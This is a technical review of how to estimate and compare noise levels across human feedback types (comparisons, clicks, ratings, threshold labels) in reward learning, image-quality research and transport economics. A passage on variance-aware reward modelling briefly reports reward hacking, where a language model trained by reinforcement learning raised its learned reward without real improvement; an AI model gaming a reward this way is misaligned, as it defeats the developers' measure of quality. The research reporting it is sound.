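Suppose that the developer has 200 comparisons and 200 clicks for the pair A and B. The standard error of an estimated log-odds is

1 / √(n p (1 − p))

where n is the number of answers and p is the probability of choosing A. This is 0.218 for comparisons and 0.146 for clicks. To get from these to the standard error of the ratio, we can use the delta method, which treats a function of the estimates as a straight line near the true values. For the ratio of two independent estimates, the squared relative errors add up:

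SE(ratio) / ratio ≈ √[(0.218 / 2)² + (0.146 / 0.5)²] ≈ 0.31

The ratio of 4 therefore has a standard error of about 1.25, and a 95% interval computed on a log scale runs from about 2.2 to 7.4. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the clicks, because their standard error of 0.146, though the smaller of the two, is large relative to their log-odds of 0.5.

Adding 200 answers per mode on B and C lowers the standard error only to 1.10, because the log-odds for those clicks are 0.25. Using the extra answers on A and B instead would lower it to 0.88. The pair with the widest gap, A and C, is the most informative here, and 200 answers per mode on that pair alone would give a standard error of 0.92.

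The next table shows how precisely 200 answers determine the log-odds in a single mode.

| True log-odds | Better option chosen | Expected errors in 200 answers | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 95 | 142% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 76 | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 54 | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 24 | 11% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.6 | 13% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.5 | 24% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.07 | 48% |

Very noisy modes give poor estimates because their log-odds are close to zero. At a true log-odds of 0.1, the worse option wins a majority of the 200 answers more than a fifth of the time, which makes the estimated ratio negative. In the other cases, dividing by a number near zero can make the ratio very large. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with one judge, GLM-4.5-Air-FP8. Its estimated coefficient was about zero, which made their confidence intervals numerically unstable, so they left the judge out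 of the calculation.

Modes with almost no errors give poor estimates for a different reason. The log-odds are estimated from how often people choose the worse option, and at a log-odds of 6 there is a 61% chance that 200 answers contain no errors, which makes the estimate infinite. The delta method does not allow for this, so the last two rows of the table are too optimistic. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* describes the same limit in theory. As β grows, the players' behaviour approaches perfect best responses, and learning their utilities becomes impossible.

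The relative error is smallest when people choose the better option about 92% of the time. A developer can move each mode towards this rate by using widely separated options for the noisy mode and closer ones for the accurate mode, as long as at least one mode covers both gaps to link them.

Xu and colleagues checked the large-sample theory in simulations with 10 to 100 models and 5 to 20 judges. Once the samples were large enough, the mean squared error of the log-coefficients was roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts.

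A design that connects all the models can be enough for identification and still give poor estimates. One experiment used data on 45 models and kept the total number of comparisons fixed while spreading them over fewer pairs of models. With just enough pairs to connect all the models, 4.4% of all pairs, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.61 with the ranking from the full design. With 8.9% of the pairs, the correlation was above 0.8.

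### Several teachers judging one pair

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) applies the same division to teachers instead of modes. At each step in its framework, a learning system chooses either to act or to ask a teacher which of two items is better. The teachers share one utility function but have different rationality coefficients and charge different prices.

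Their Theorem 6.1 estimates the coefficients from a single pair of items in which item i is worse than item j. If P is the probability that a teacher prefers i, the estimate is

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1)

This is the log-odds of choosing the better item. It equals the teacher's true β times the utility gap, so if the gap is known, dividing by it gives β. If the gap is unknown, it scales every teacher's estimate equally, so the ratios between estimates are still correct as long as all the teachers judge the same pair. The method requires knowing which item is better, and because it uses only one reward difference, it cannot test whether the teachers share a utility function.

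Freedman and colleagues tested the estimator in 100 simulations with two teachers, whose coefficients were 0.01 and 1.0. In each simulation, the system acted at random for 1,000 steps, and the researchers then rescaled the two estimates so that the larger was 1.0. They took the mean squared error of 0.061 as evidence that the procedure is accurate.

That error is large for the noisy teacher, because its square root is about 0.25, or 25 times the teacher's true coefficient. The rescaling sets the larger estimate to 1.0, so whenever the reliable teacher has the larger estimate, all of the error comes from the noisy one. Guessing zero for the noisy teacher would have given a squared error of 0.0001. The result suggests that the procedure can usually tell a nearly random teacher from a reliable one, but does not show that the procedure can measure a ratio of 100 between their coefficients.

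Such a ratio is hard to measure because the same pair can be too difficult for one teacher and too easy for the other. In the paper's running example, a system recommends research papers to a student, and the most and least relevant kinds of paper have utilities of 8 and 1. With this gap of 7, a teacher with β = 0.01 picks the more relevant kind 51.7% of the time, while a teacher with β = 1 picks it 99.9% of the time and would probably make no errors in 200 answers.

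Freedman and colleagues also use the theorem in a case study of COVID-19 vaccine trials, where the "teachers" are diagnostic tests. They treat a test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, as the probability that it "prefers" a healthy patient to an infected one. The resulting coefficients are 0.36 for symptom surveys, 1.32 for antigen tests and 2.54 for RT-PCR laboratory tests.

If the utility gap between the two patients is one unit, these coefficients correspond to sensitivities of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the case study also assigns a utility of 8 to a patient without symptoms and 0.5 to a patient with fever, a gap of 7.5. With that gap, the same coefficients would mean that surveys pick the healthier patient 94% of the time and antigen tests 99.995% of the time. The accuracy of the simulated tests therefore depends on the size of the gap, although the ratio between the coefficients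 for RT-PCR tests and surveys stays at about 7.

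## How can ratings and comparisons be put on one scale?

Comparisons and clicks are both choices between options, so dividing the log-odds of one by those of the other gives the ratio of their rationality coefficients. Ratings, however, are in stars or points, and nobody knows in advance how many points a unit of reward is worth. A rating model therefore includes a conversion between reward and points, which must be estimated from the data along with the noise.

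### Two models of a rating

The ordered-category model is the cutpoint model described earlier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rater's error, so that β can stand for comparisons alone:

P(rating k) = G((ψₖ − R)/σ) − G((ψₖ₋₁ − R)/σ)

Here R is the reward, ψₖ is again the upper cutpoint of category k, and G is the cumulative distribution function of an error with standard deviation 1. For the ordered logit, the rationality coefficient for ratings is 1.81/σ.

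Suppose that on a three-star scale 92% of raters give response A more than one star, 62% give B more than one star, and 38% give C more than one star. The log-odds are about 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Each number measures a response's distance from the same cutpoint, so subtracting one from another cancels the cutpoint and leaves a gap of about 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C.

Ratings therefore determine every reward gap divided by σ, and comparisons determine every gap multiplied by β. Dividing the comparison value by the rating value cancels the gap and leaves βσ. This product is all that can be identified about the noise, because the unit of reward is still free. In the example, the rating log-odds equal the comparison log-odds, so the two kinds of feedback have the same coefficient and βσ is 1.81.

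The linear model suits sliders that run from 0 to 100:

y = a + bR + noise of standard deviation σ

The rating y of an item with zero reward averages a, each unit of reward adds b points, and the rating noise σ is now in points. Ratings determine b times every reward gap, and the scatter among ratings of the same item determines σ. Comparisons determine β times every reward gap. Dividing by the same gap's value from ratings gives β/b, and multiplying by σ gives βσ/b. Since σ/b is the rating noise in reward units, βσ/b measures the noise in ratings relative to the noise in comparisons, as βσ does in the ordered model.

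Suppose A, B and C receive average ratings of 70, 50 and 40, and that ratings of any one response have a standard deviation of 15 points. In comparisons, the log-odds are again 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C. A gap of 20 points then corresponds to a log-odds of 2, so β/b is 0.1 per point and βσ/b is 1.5. If we set β = 1, a unit of reward is worth 10 points and the rating noise is 1.5 units. If we set β = 0.1, a unit is worth one point and the noise is 15 units.

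The rating gaps of 20 and 10 points also have the same two-to-one ratio as the log-odds. If the ratios differed, ratings and comparisons might reflect different rewards, or raters might use the slider unevenly. Three responses would not be enough to distinguish these explanations.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proves the limit on identification for thumbs-up ratings, which have a single cutpoint. To set the unit, the paper fixes the standard deviation of the items' utilities in the prior. The developer then estimates how often a comparison of two random items agrees with their true order. If the estimate is 75% and the standard deviation is 1, the coefficient for comparisons is 0.71. With a standard deviation of 10, it would be 0.071.

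A learned cutpoint fixes the zero of the scale but not its unit. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score the model learns along with the others. The modeller chooses one distribution of possible answers for ratings and another for comparisons. These choices fix the relative noise before any data arrive, and the model has no separate coefficient for each type of feedback. With a fixed budget, mixing ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and an algorithm directed comparisons towards those items.

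Cutpoints can also apply to comparisons, when annotators report that one response is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn cutpoints on the difference between the two responses' rewards. They prove that if some choice of reward and cutpoints puts every training example in the right category, the fit has no finite solution unless the learner penalises large parameters. In that case, the reward and the cutpoints could grow together without limit if there were no penalty, so the strength of the penalty determines their scale.

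### One noisy evaluation or two

A comparison contains two noisy evaluations and a rating contains only one. Suppose that a person's impression of any item has a Gaussian error of standard deviation s, whichever kind of feedback they give. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2 s, so

P(i over j) = Φ((Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / (√2 s))

P(rating of i above cutpoint ψ) = Φ((Rᵢ − ψ) / s)

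where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The coefficient is 1/(√2 s) for comparisons and 1/s for ratings. With s = 1, the person prefers an item to one that is a unit worse 76% of the time, but rates an item above a cutpoint one unit below it 84% of the time. Someone who read these coefficients as measures of care would conclude that the person is 41% more rational when rating, although the noise in each impression is the same.

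The factor of √2 also applies to the standard deviations of Gumbel errors. But a single Gumbel error is lopsided, while the difference between two is symmetric, so no change of coefficient makes the two curves match exactly.

The argument assumes that the cutpoint is fixed. Goldberger and Rudi let their rating noise include uncertainty about the cutpoint's location. If a rater's cutpoint varied between occasions with the same standard deviation s as the impression, a rating would contain two independent errors of equal size, and the factor of √2 would disappear.

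### Ratings and comparisons of image quality

Researchers who study image compression have faced this problem for years, because some of their datasets contain ratings and others contain comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, fit one set of quality scores to both. They use Gaussian errors and a linear model written in the opposite direction:

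quality = a × rating + b

Their a converts rating points into quality, so it corresponds to 1/b in the earlier notation. Their b aligns the zeros of the two scales. Their third parameter, c, is the noise in a rating divided by the noise in one of the two impressions behind a comparison. It therefore compares noise per image, with the factor of √2 already removed.

The paper's equation is ambiguous about the unit of c. Read literally, it sets the rating noise, before the conversion to quality, at c times the comparison noise, so c would depend on whether raters used a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues interpret c = 1.5 as 50% more noise in ratings, which makes sense only if both kinds of noise are in the same unit. Their interpretation is more plausible because the literal one implies rating noise of about 1.6 points, which is very little on a 100-point scale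 and more than the full range of a scale from 0 to 1.

Quality is measured in just-objectionable differences (JODs). Two images are one JOD apart if 75% of observers choose the better one, and two JODs apart if 91% do. The scale is normalised by setting s to 1.048, so if observers became twice as careful, the same images would be twice as many JODs apart.

#### Is the relation linear?

The linear model predicts that average ratings plotted against scores from comparisons alone will fall on a straight line. The correlation between the two was 0.977 for 60 compressed high-dynamic-range (HDR) videos and 0.903 in absolute value for images from TID2013, a large collection of distorted photographs. For a few of the worst TID2013 images, comparisons implied a greater loss of quality than ratings did. This pattern would appear if raters had little room left on the scale for those images, but Pérez-Ortiz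 and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to justify a curve.

Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later tried several polynomials in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) and again found that a straight line described the relation well. The two studies support the linear model for image quality, especially away from the ends of the scale. They do not show that people rate a language model's answers the same way.

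#### Comparing different pictures

Most studies of image quality compare only versions of the same photograph, so no comparisons connect the scores of different photographs. A researcher could link the scores by giving every undistorted original a score of zero, but errors would accumulate for images far from the original in quality.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore add comparisons between different photographs. The first set of TID2013 comparisons contained such islands, and to join them the group had earlier collected 15,000 more comparisons, both across photographs and with the undistorted originals. For the HDR videos, comparisons across content narrowed the confidence intervals and made the relation between scores and ratings closer to linear. Comparing different scenes might be harder. An experiment with ten participants found no significant increase in noise, but with so few people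 it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Ratings can also join islands if raters use the scale in the same way on each island. Comparisons within each island show how much reward a rating point is worth, and the ratings then give the distance between the islands. When participants estimated the ages of people in one set of photographs, the comparisons alone were too disconnected to produce a scale, but combining them with ratings produced one.

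The disconnected groups of items are larger when researchers merge whole datasets. An image that scores 4 out of 5 in one experiment may score 2 in another where the other images are better or the instructions differ. gfxdisp's *pwcmp_rating_unified*, the code published with the 2019 paper, therefore estimates a separate a, b and c for each dataset and relies on the user to supply comparisons between datasets.

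Mikhailiuk and colleagues merged four datasets in this way, using 4,159 images in all and 6,000 new comparisons from 20 participants. On held-out comparisons between datasets, the merged scores had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with people's choices. An earlier method that aligned datasets using automatic quality measures reached 0.56. They also trained a neural network to predict a common score and convert it to each dataset's own scale, without any comparisons between datasets. Its rank correlation was 0.27, which suggests that a flexible model is a poor substitute for data that link the scales.

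#### Noise and time

The table lists Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' estimates of c and the ratio of coefficients, √2/c, that each implies in the Gaussian model.

| Task | c | Coefficient for ratings ÷ coefficient for comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.81 |
| HDR video quality | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Image quality, TID2013 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 1.55 |
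| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Image quality, LIVE | 0.8 | 1.77 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 0.76 | 1.86 |

On TID2013, observers confused images more when rating them than when comparing them, yet the coefficient is 14% higher for ratings than for comparisons. Ratings on this dataset can look more or less rational than comparisons, depending on whether we count noise per image or per answer.

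The values also vary too much to support a general rule about which mode is noisier. TID2013 and LIVE both measure image quality, but c is above 1 for one and below 1 for the other. The four values for tasks other than image and video quality are less certain. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues warn that these values partly reflect how many answers each mode had, which would not affect a true ratio of noise levels.

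Comparisons were faster than ratings in both experiments that timed individual answers. Participants took 1.2 seconds to compare two HDR videos and 6.1 seconds to rate one, not counting a fixed viewing time. In the TID2013 experiment, participants took 3.4 seconds per comparison and 7.7 seconds per rating, including viewing. In simulations with the TID2013 times and c = 1.24, comparisons gave more accurate scores than ratings for the same total time. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend running a pilot study with both methods, then using ratings if c is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1.

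### Fixed quality thresholds

A JOD depends on how noisy people's comparisons are, so it cannot give a unit of reward that is independent of noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use fixed thresholds instead. Their aim is to separate how good a response from a language model is on average from how much people disagree about it. They give each response a mean reward r and its own standard deviation s, and predict comparisons by

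P(1 over 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Comparisons cannot determine both r and s. As in the usual trade-off between reward and noise, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive factor leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its perceived quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. The probability of passing threshold k is

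qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ) / s)

Let zₖ be the point at which the cumulative normal curve equals qₖ. Then r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.933 and 0.691. These probabilities correspond to z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, so the standard deviation is 2/(1.5 − 0.5) = 2 and the mean is −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2. With only one threshold, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and any positive standard deviation would fit.

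The same probabilities give different answers if the thresholds move:

| Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In every row, the standard deviation equals the gap between the thresholds, and the mean is 1.5 times that gap above the lower threshold. The labels determine these proportions, and the thresholds set the unit and the zero point. The reward would be in euros if the thresholds were known prices in euros, but if a developer just assigns them the values −1 and 1, those values are only a normalisation.

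The distance between the thresholds also affects how precisely s can be estimated. With 200 independent ratings of the response in the example, the standard error of s is about 13% of its value. If the thresholds were at 0.9 and 1.1 instead, it would be 37%, because few ratings would fall between them. A threshold far out in the tails is uninformative too, since nearly every rating falls on the same side of it.

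#### An assumption about the two modes

The thresholds alone identify the mean and the standard deviation, so comparisons add evidence about the same numbers. Fang and colleagues assume that a response has the same noise in both modes, which means c = 1 in the terms of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Comparisons can test this assumption. Suppose that a second response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 according to its threshold labels. The model predicts that people prefer the first response 76% of the time. If they actually prefer it 84% of the time, the noise per response in comparisons is only about 1.4, and c is about 1.4. The estimates of c for images suggest that a model of this kind should estimate c from the data.

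#### Results on four preference datasets

Existing preference datasets rarely contain labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. They scored each response with a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek judge models, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The unit of the learned reward therefore depends on how widely another model's scores vary. Each response also gets both its labels from a single score, so the labels don't directly show how much people disagree about that response.

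They trained reward models on four datasets that record several judgments of each pair of responses: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The next table gives the accuracy of the models built on Llama-3.2-3B on RewardBench, a separate test of whether a reward model prefers the better response.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
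| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Gaussian, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Thresholds, Skywork labels | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Thresholds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Fang and colleagues also report overall gains on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, training on PersonalLLM gave accuracies of 60.7% to 61.2% with thresholds and 59.2% to 59.5% without. The exception was training on MultiPref, where thresholds did not improve accuracy on PPE-P. The plain Bradley–Terry model reached 59.3%, compared with 58.2% for the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels.

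Identifying the unit cannot explain these gains, because a common shift or scaling does not affect the predicted probability of any comparison. The improvement probably comes from the information about quality in the new labels, which none of the three baselines received. The labels may also have made training more stable. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same labels would have been a more informative baseline.

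A simulation with known true means and standard deviations provides better evidence for the identification result. The model with thresholds recovered both, while the Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone did not. The threshold model's advantage shrank but persisted when up to 40% of the threshold labels were corrupted.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to select or train a language model's responses, and evaluated the results with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. Selecting the best of several responses worked better with thresholds, and better still when a multiple of s was subtracted from the score to penalise uncertain responses. This selection does not need a known unit either, since scaling r and s together preserves the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the Gaussian model without thresholds soon led to reward hacking, in which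 the language model raises its learned reward without improving its UltraRM-13b score. Training remained stable with the models that had thresholds.

### Raters who use the scale differently

Using one threshold or conversion rate for everyone ignores differences in how people use a scale. One person may give 80 points to a response that satisfies them, while another reserves 80 for an exceptional one. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) models these differences for ratings from 0 to 100. It gives each rater their own offset and slope, the a and b of the linear model, and takes R from a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons.

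A line fitted separately to each rater would be unreliable because most people give few ratings. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all raters, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

Suppose the average slope is 10 points per unit of reward, and one rater's own data give an estimate of 16. If slopes vary between raters with a variance of 4 and this estimate has a sampling variance of 12, the weight on the rater's own estimate is 0.25 and the adjusted slope is 11.5.

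Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, using ratings from 1,394 people. PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's held-out ratings by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3. Fitting a separate line for each person without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. On PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful something is, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

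On PRISM, adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slope. The offset still helped when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information, which shows that much of the improvement comes from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low ratings.

These offsets can distort estimates of how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons. In the earlier example, a single rater's noise of 15 points gave βσ/b = 1.5. If offsets also varied between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that fits one line to all raters would estimate the noise as 18 points and βσ/b as 1.8. Comparisons would be unaffected, because a person's offset cancels when the same person judges both responses. The rating likelihood of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues has no personal offsets, so their c includes differences between raters' offsets as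 well as any inconsistency in individual raters.

PEBS does not change which of two responses a rater should prefer, as long as the rater's slope is positive. Its accuracy at predicting preferences on PRISM was 68.34% with and without the personal adjustments. The adjustments made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given at least five ratings.

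The method can fail badly when the underlying reward model is unsuitable. One test on HelpSteer2 grouped coherence ratings by prompt instead of by rater. In that test, the method reduced the error by 42% with a reward model built on Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with one built on Llama-3-8B and by 110% with one built on Yi-1.5-34B.

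## What have economists found when they pooled real and hypothetical choices?

A transport planner who wants to predict how many people would use a new railway needs more than records of past trips. Economists call the choices in these records revealed preferences. People had to pay the fare and sit through the journey they chose, but the records cover only existing options, whose attributes often vary together. If faster trains always cost more, for example, the planner cannot separate the effect of speed from that of price. Planners therefore also use surveys that ask people to choose between invented trips. These choices, called stated preferences, can cover any option, and the survey designer can vary speed and price independently, but respondents face no consequences for a careless answer.

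Economists who combined real and hypothetical choices had to allow for different amounts of noise in each. Bradley and Daly (1992) recount in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) fitted both kinds of data with a single likelihood, in which the attributes had the same weights but the errors could have different variances. They used Dutch data from reports of real trips and two survey experiments. The method needed special programming, so Bradley and Daly found a way to run it on standard software, which Hensher and Bradley presented to marketing researchers in 1993. That year, Swait and Louviere published a test of whether two datasets reflect the same preferences.

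Economists call β the scale parameter, so their "relative scale" is a ratio of two rationality coefficients, not of two reward sizes.

### The Swait–Louviere test

Suppose a researcher has records of commuters' real train trips and their answers to a survey about hypothetical trips. The test has five steps.

When we fit each of the two datasets alone, the software sets β = 1, so each fitted weight is the dataset's true β times the weight in the reward.

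| Attribute | Real trips | Survey | Survey ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, per euro | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Travel time, per minute | −0.040 | −0.019 | 0.48 |
| Each change of train | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

One check is to plot one set of weights against the other. If the preferences are the same, the points lie on a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the ratio of the two βs. Here the slope is about 0.5. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) recommends the plot only as a diagnostic, because it ignores sampling error. The paper also leaves out the constants for each option, such as "train" or "bus". These constants capture the average effect of everything the researcher did not measure, which can differ between a survey and real life even when preferences do not.

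Researchers can fit one model to both datasets, with shared weights but a relative scale estimated from the data. *Becoming an Expert in Conjoint Analysis*, a textbook from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, describes a simple way to do this. The researcher multiplies all the attributes in the second dataset by a trial constant, refits the model, and adjusts the constant until the log-likelihood stops improving.

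A researcher can test whether the weights are equal by comparing the fit of separate models with that of a joint model. Suppose the separate models have log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −2,000, and the joint model has −3,001.5. The test statistic is twice the loss of 1.5, or 3.0. Three weights give two restrictions, one fewer than the number of weights, so the 5% threshold is 5.99 and the researcher does not reject equal weights. Sawtooth Software instead gives the number of restrictions as one more than the number of weights, which would raise the threshold to 9.49 and make real differences in preference harder to detect.

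If the weights pass, the researcher tests whether the scales are equal by refitting the joint model with the same β for both datasets. If the log-likelihood falls to −3,020, the test statistic is 37. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for one restriction, so the scales differ, and the survey answers are noisier than the real choices.

The order matters because a difference in noise can look like a difference in preference. If the researcher had tested for equal weights without letting the scale differ between real and hypothetical choices, the statistic would have been 40 on three restrictions, far above the threshold of 7.81. The difference in noise accounts for 37 of those 40 points, but the researcher could easily have concluded that people want different things when the money is hypothetical.

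Testing the scale first would not work either, because both models in the last step assume shared weights. If the weights differ, the fitted scale is only a compromise between the ratios of the weights, as it was for the clicks and comparisons that did not share a reward. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* (2023) compared survey choices in South Africa and Zimbabwe and rejected equal weights, with a test statistic of 44.47. It therefore could not test for a difference in scale and modelled the two countries separately.

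Swait and Louviere compared a survey task in which people chose between two options with one in which they judged whether a single option was acceptable. Bradley and Daly (1994) report in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* that Swait and Louviere found the same relative weights in both tasks and somewhat less noise in the choices between two options. By 1999, Hensher and colleagues could cite more than a dozen tests on different sources of data, few of which seriously rejected the hypothesis of common preferences.

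### Recreation sites in Alberta

Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams (1992), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, studied where people in southwestern Alberta went to fish, swim and boat. In a telephone survey, people reported their August 1991 trips, which gave 730 usable trips to 24 sites. 413 of these people also completed a "recreation game" of 16 choices. Each choice was between an invented lake or reservoir, an invented river or stream, and staying away from the water.

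Fitted separately, the two models seemed to describe different preferences. An extra kilometre of travel lowered the fitted reward by 0.028 in the trip data but only 0.007 in the survey. Once the scale could differ between the two datasets, the test for equal weights gave a statistic of 0.003 on two restrictions, which is no evidence that the weights differed. The test for equal scales gave 294.83 on one restriction, which overwhelmingly rejects equal scales. The weights in the joint model, which uses the scale of the real trips, are about 4.2 times those from the survey alone, so the β for survey choices was about 0.24 times the β for real trips.

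This is strong evidence of a difference in scale, but weaker evidence of common preferences. Two restrictions can cover only three weights, and the models shared more attributes than that. As printed, the estimates show a preference for sites without swimming areas in the trip data alone, but for sites with them in the survey answers. Adamowicz and colleagues point out that the attributes of the real sites were too closely correlated for the trip data to separate all their effects, which may explain the reversal.

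The scale also affected the policy conclusions. The researchers estimated the benefit of a plan to change river flows and build a reservoir. Across residence zones, the benefit ranged from $4.29 to $8.06 per trip under the survey model, but from $0.46 to $3.99 under the trip model. Noise alone could explain part of this gap. A low β spreads the predicted visits more evenly over the 24 sites, so the model predicts more visits to improved sites that people would rarely visit in reality. Under the joint model, the benefit ranged from $0.21 to $5.29, closer to the values from real trips.

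### Are survey choices noisier than real ones?

Morikawa's study of rail and car travel in the Netherlands gave a similar ratio. Hensher and colleagues report that β for the survey answers was 0.27 times β for real trips, and that the test did not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same in both. They interpret 0.27 to mean that the survey answers had about four times the error variance, but it implies about four times the standard deviation and almost 14 times the variance.

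Bradley and Daly had expected the opposite, because a survey isolates people from many of the outside influences on a real choice, though they recognised that it could also introduce new ones. Data on commuters in six Australian cities fit their expectation better. Hensher and Louviere (1998) report scale parameters between 0.40 and 0.56 for the travel modes in the survey, with real trips set to 1.

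A smaller number here means less noise, so these numbers are not more evidence of noisy surveys. Dividing the joint model's cost weight of −0.283 by 0.51, the parameter for driving alone, gives −0.56, close to the −0.55 estimated from the survey data only. The β for survey choices was therefore about twice the β for real trips.

The commuters' real and hypothetical choices may also have reflected different preferences. The two datasets have log-likelihoods of −2,366.8 and −266.3 when fitted separately, while the joint model has a log-likelihood of −2,647.5, even though it gives each survey mode its own scale. A model with one scale for the whole survey could fit no better, so the Swait–Louviere statistic for equal weights would be at least 28.7, above the threshold of 11.1 for the five restrictions on six shared weights. If the preferences do differ, the factor of two does not measure relative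 noise alone.

#### Repeated answers from one person

Hensher and Louviere obtained these estimates with Bradley and Daly's shortcut, which uses software for nested logit. This model groups similar options into branches and gives each branch a parameter that rescales its rewards. If the researcher puts each survey option in its own branch, this parameter becomes the survey's relative scale.

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, object that the shortcut treats every choice as independent. In their example, which appears to use the same Australian data, each commuter reported one real trip and made three choices in the survey. Someone who dislikes buses would tend to avoid them in all four choices, but the model treats these as four separate pieces of evidence. Likelihood-ratio tests also assume independence, so they can overstate the evidence against equal weights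 or equal scales.

Their alternative is a mixed logit model, in which the weights vary between people and each person's taste for certain modes of transport carries over from one answer to the next. Fitted to 2,688 choices, it raised the log-likelihood from −2,668.1 to −2,324.7. The estimated value of an hour saved in a car rose from 3.81 to 7.87 Australian dollars, while the value of an hour saved on public transport fell from 5.85 to 4.77.

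The difference in scale largely disappeared. The ratio of β in the survey to β in real trips was 1.08 for buses and 1.06 for trains, neither significantly different from 1. For cars it was 2.96, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 3.3. The new model also added varying weights and personal tastes, so it is unclear how much of the change came from correcting for repeated answers. The comparison still shows that a relative scale can depend heavily on what else the model includes.

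### Rankings and fatigue

Noise can also change within a single survey. Bradley and Daly studied about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm, who ranked nine cards describing different bus services, then did the same for bus stops and vehicles. A ranking of nine cards can be treated as eight choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on down to the last pair. Bradley and Daly gave each choice its own scale, relative to the first.

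| Choice | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

By the last pair, the standard deviation of the errors was four to five times that in the first choice. To check whether the method itself had produced this pattern, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with equal noise at every position. None of the scales estimated from these rankings differed significantly from 1.

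The weights also changed down the ranking, so the table does not measure noise alone. Fitting a separate model to each position improved the log-likelihood by 175, 108 and 180 units in the three experiments. This gives likelihood-ratio statistics of 350, 216 and 360, compared with thresholds of about 51, 44 and 58. People may consider different attributes when they choose between two bad options than when they pick a favourite. Bradley and Daly recommend using only the first three or four positions and estimating a separate scale for each.

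They also looked for fatigue, using 2,929 choices between pairs of Dutch train services. Each person made about 13 choices, in random order after an easy first one. The scale, relative to that of the second choice, was 1.22 for the third, 0.62 for the eleventh and 0.24 for the fifteenth and later ones. Allowing for these differences in scale hardly changed the relative weights. The value of an hour's travel was 11.60 guilders with a single scale and 11.56 with a separate scale for each position.

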